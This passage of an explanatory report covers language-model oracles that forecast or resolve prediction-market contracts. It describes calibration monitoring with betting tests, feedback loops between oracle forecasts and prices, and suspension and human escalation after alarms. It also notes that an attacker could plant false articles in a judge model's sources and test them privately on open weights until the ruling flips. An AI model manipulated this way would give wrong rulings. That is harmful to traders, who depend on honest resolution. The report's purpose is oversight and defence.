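| UMA's truth bot | Ran alongside human proposers in 2025 | UMA provides the oracle that the bot is meant to serve | Accuracy, overall and for some topics |
| Resolver of Vass and colleagues | Tested on resolved markets | Chainlink provides oracle services | Accuracy, overall and by topic |
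| Hall's fixed judge | Proposal | Hall works with the venture firm a16z's research lab and advises blockchain protocols | None |
| Gensyn's oracle | Proposal, with development under way | Gensyn is building its own oracle | Theoretical results only |

Polymarket is making it easier to add new resolvers. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that Polymarket's new system can take rulings from UMA, Chainlink and other sources. Polymarket tentatively plans to start using it for new markets on 2 November 2026.

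### What a fixed model gains and loses

A fixed model is harder to manipulate because nobody can change its weights or prompt after placing a bet. It is also easier to monitor because every resolved question adds to the record of the same model. An operator who changes versions has to start collecting evidence again.

The drawback is that the model's knowledge gets older. If a contract opens nine months after the model's training cutoff and ends a year later, that knowledge will be 21 months out of date when the model decides the outcome. Web search can supply newer facts, but the model may fail to search for the right ones, or may misread a report that assumes knowledge of recent events.

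A commitment to a commercial model also depends on the company that runs it. The contract's creator can record a version name but not the weights, and the company may later retire that version or change its settings. Open weights avoid this problem, since anyone can keep a copy. But a copy also lets an attacker write false articles and test them in private until one changes the ruling. Hall acknowledges that someone could plant stories in the sources named in a prompt, and recommends using several independent sources.

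A contract that locks in a model provides no way to respond if the model later proves unreliable. Committing to a replacement procedure as well would be safer, and traders would still know the rules before betting. For example, the contract could name a backup model and state the measured error rate at which people would take over.

### When oracles and markets influence each other

An oracle that uses the market price is not an independent check on that price. UMA's truth bot compares its answers with market prices before publishing them. The trading agent described in *Can AI Reason About Politics?* interprets news about Kalshi contracts and compares it with the price before giving an estimate. Seeing the price can improve accuracy, but it makes agreement with the price weak evidence that either is right.

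The oracle can also influence the market, if traders act on its forecasts. Suppose an oracle's own evidence suggests 80%, and it always publishes the average of 80% and the market price. The price starts at 50%, so the oracle publishes 65%. If traders move the price halfway towards that, it rises to 57.5%, and the next forecast is about 69%. After five rounds the price is about 73%, and both keep approaching 80%. The oracle and the market now seem to confirm each other, although no new evidence has arrived, and if 80% was wrong, the error has spread to the market.

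Later prices are an unreliable early warning of miscalibration when the oracle's own forecasts influence them. An operator may take it as a good sign that prices moved towards the forecasts, even though the oracle caused the movement. Checking a resolver's rulings against prices is also risky, because a trader could push the price in a thin market towards the wrong outcome and make a correct ruling look suspicious.

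Operators can limit the problem by recording a forecast made without the price, along with the price just before publication. They can also measure the oracle's influence by publishing forecasts for a random half of the contracts. If prices move an average of 4 points towards the forecast when it is published and 1 point when it isn't, publication accounts for about 3 points of the movement.

### A monitoring routine

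UMA already monitors the accuracy of its human proposers, but not their calibration, since they don't state probabilities. Polymarket can let only proposers on an approved list propose a market's outcome. Every month UMA adds proposers who were right at least 95% of the time over the past six months and removes those who fall below that, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). Incorrect proposals fell by 59% in the first month, but this compares only two months, so the drop may have other causes.

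The first version of the list required at least 20 proposals, but UMA soon reduced this to five. Proposers outside the original list had been right 85.8% of the time. A proposer with that accuracy has a 46% chance of getting five out of five right, but only a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20. A monitor with too little data will therefore approve many unreliable sources.

A routine for a language-model oracle could have five steps:

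1. Log every forecast or ruling at the time, with the full contract rules, model version, prompt, settings, evidence and market price. Also record the topic, the deadline, the market regime and whether anyone traded on the answer.
2. Compare new inputs with those from the period used for calibration.
3. Score outcomes by topic, time to the deadline and market regime.
4. Test calibration as outcomes arrive.
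5. Recalibrate, escalate or suspend according to rules written in advance.

Monitoring inputs can give a warning before any contract resolves. Suppose sport has made up 67% of questions, but only 50 of the latest 100. Chance would typically move this share by about 5 points, so a fall of 17 is a clear sign of change. The operator can track the number of articles per question, the share of questions without a price, and the average forecast in the same way. These checks can't detect a change in how evidence relates to outcomes, and a change in inputs may be harmless.

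It is better to test a few groups chosen in advance, such as the topics with the most money at stake, because testing every possible group separately isn't practical. Ten topics, three time horizons and two market regimes make 60 groups. If each needs 70 resolved questions, the operator has to wait for 4,200 outcomes.

### Testing calibration by betting

An ordinary statistical test requires the operator to choose the number of questions in advance. If the operator instead repeats the test after every outcome and stops at the first significant result, even a perfectly calibrated oracle will eventually fail it.

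Betting tests avoid this. The statisticians Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel used them to compare forecasters, and later worked on calibration tests with Sebastian Arnold. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas developed related methods for models in use, with alarms that go off only when errors rise by more than a tolerated amount.

The operator starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against the oracle at the odds its forecasts imply. Suppose the oracle says 90%, but the operator suspects the true rate is 80%. After each outcome, the operator multiplies the money by the suspected probability of that outcome divided by the oracle's probability:

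Event occurs: 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89

Event does not occur: 0.2/0.1 = 2

If the oracle is right, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that a series of fair bets ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long it continues or how often the operator looks. Reaching $20 is therefore 20-to-1 evidence against the oracle.

If the true rate is 80%, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

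0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln 2 ≈ 0.0444

per question. Reaching $20 requires growth of ln 20 ≈ 3.00, which takes about 67 questions, or roughly 70 because the last step usually overshoots. The number varies a lot. About half of the alarms would come within 60 questions, but about one in ten would take 150 or more.

An ordinary test planned for exactly 70 questions would detect the problem about 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for the betting test by that point. But the betting test lets the operator check after every outcome and stop early if the evidence is strong.

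A poor guess about the true rate slows the test but doesn't cause extra false alarms. If the true rate is 80%, the test takes about 85 questions when betting on 85% and about 160 when betting on 70%. Betting on 60% usually loses the money. An operator who is unsure can split the dollar equally among four guesses. If one of them is 80%, that bet alone brings the total to $20 after about 100 questions.

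For a mixture of forecasts, the operator can choose each bet with a recalibration map that uses only earlier outcomes. The logarithm of the money then equals how much the map has reduced the oracle's total log loss. When the money reaches $20 and triggers the alarm, the map has reduced that loss by about 3.

The same calculation applies to a price forecaster. If its 90% intervals miss 20% of the time, the alarm takes about 70 trading days, or 14 weeks, to go off. A crash may be over by then, so this test can't replace methods that widen the intervals after each miss.

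Three practical problems can make the test misleading or slow:

- **Linked contracts.** Suppose ten contracts at 90% all depend on one event. If the event doesn't happen, ten separate bets turn $1 into $1,024, although a calibrated oracle would be wrong here one time in ten. The operator should use the average multiplier for linked contracts, which in this case is 2.
- **A long good record.** After 100 well-calibrated forecasts, the test's dollar will typically have fallen to about 3 cents. If the oracle then becomes overconfident, the test needs about 80 extra questions just to recover. Starting a new test each quarter avoids this, but each test adds up to a 5% chance of a false alarm.
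- **Many topics.** Ten separate tests have up to about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if they are independent. Raising the threshold to $200 for each keeps the overall chance below 5%, but the average alarm then takes about 120 questions.

### Why alarms come late

The test counts resolved questions, so waiting for outcomes delays the alarm. Suppose an oracle makes one 90% forecast a day, each contract takes 30 days to resolve, and the true rate falls to 80%. The alarm comes after about 100 days, by which time the oracle has made about 100 overconfident forecasts. A trader who bought 100 contracts on each at 85 cents would expect to lose 5 cents per contract, or about $500 in total. Operators can use this calculation to limit their stakes so that they can afford the expected losses before the alarm.

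Disputes add more delay. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a market held up by a dispute over whether an interim agreement meets the market's requirement of a "permanent" peace. Until such a market resolves, the operator can't score forecasts of its outcome.

Disputed questions tend to be harder, so leaving them out of the error rate makes the oracle look more accurate than it is. Suppose a resolver makes 100 rulings, 5 of which are disputed. It gets 4 of the 95 undisputed rulings wrong and 3 of the 5 disputed ones. Until the disputes end, its measured error rate is 4.2%, but its true error rate is 7%.

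When a resolver's answer becomes the official outcome, comparing its rulings with official outcomes will never show an error. Disputes reveal some mistakes, but only when someone notices them and thinks a challenge is worth risking the bond. The operator therefore needs people to check a random sample of rulings, including undisputed ones.

These checks can take a long time to reveal a problem. If a resolver's rulings at 98% confidence are right only 94% of the time, a betting test needs about 110 checked rulings to detect the error. If people check 5% of rulings, the resolver will have made more than 2,200 by then. Checking a larger share of high-value contracts would shorten the delay, if the operator scores those contracts separately or corrects for the different sampling rates.

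### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on what changed, which is one reason to keep a detailed log.

| What the log shows | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model version or new settings | Return to the old version, or recalibrate on outcomes from the new one |
| A different mix of familiar topics | Reweight old results and recalibrate |
| Missing news or prices | Suspend affected forecasts until the source works again |
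| More errors in one topic, with no visible cause | Escalate that topic to people |
| More errors in most topics, with no visible cause | Suspend automatic use |

Recalibrating immediately on the outcomes that caused the alarm can overcorrect. In the test of 90% forecasts, an alarm after 29 questions requires that eight of the events did not happen, so only 72% did. If the true rate is 80%, a correction fitted to those outcomes would lower the forecasts too far. The operator can make a smaller correction at first and adjust it as more contracts resolve.

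Suspension works only if the system can stop and someone can take over. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a reversible pause that UMA's developers added to its oracle contracts. The pause can stop a request before anyone proposes an outcome. A trading system could stop opening new positions, and a resolver could send its cases to people.

A suspended oracle should keep making forecasts or rulings that nobody acts on, much as UMA's truth bot did, so that the operator has new evidence for deciding when to restart it. The same betting method can test for recovery by betting against the faulty rate of 80%. If the repaired oracle's 90% forecasts now come true 90% of the time, the test needs about 80 more resolved questions to reach evidence of 20 to 1 that the old fault has gone.
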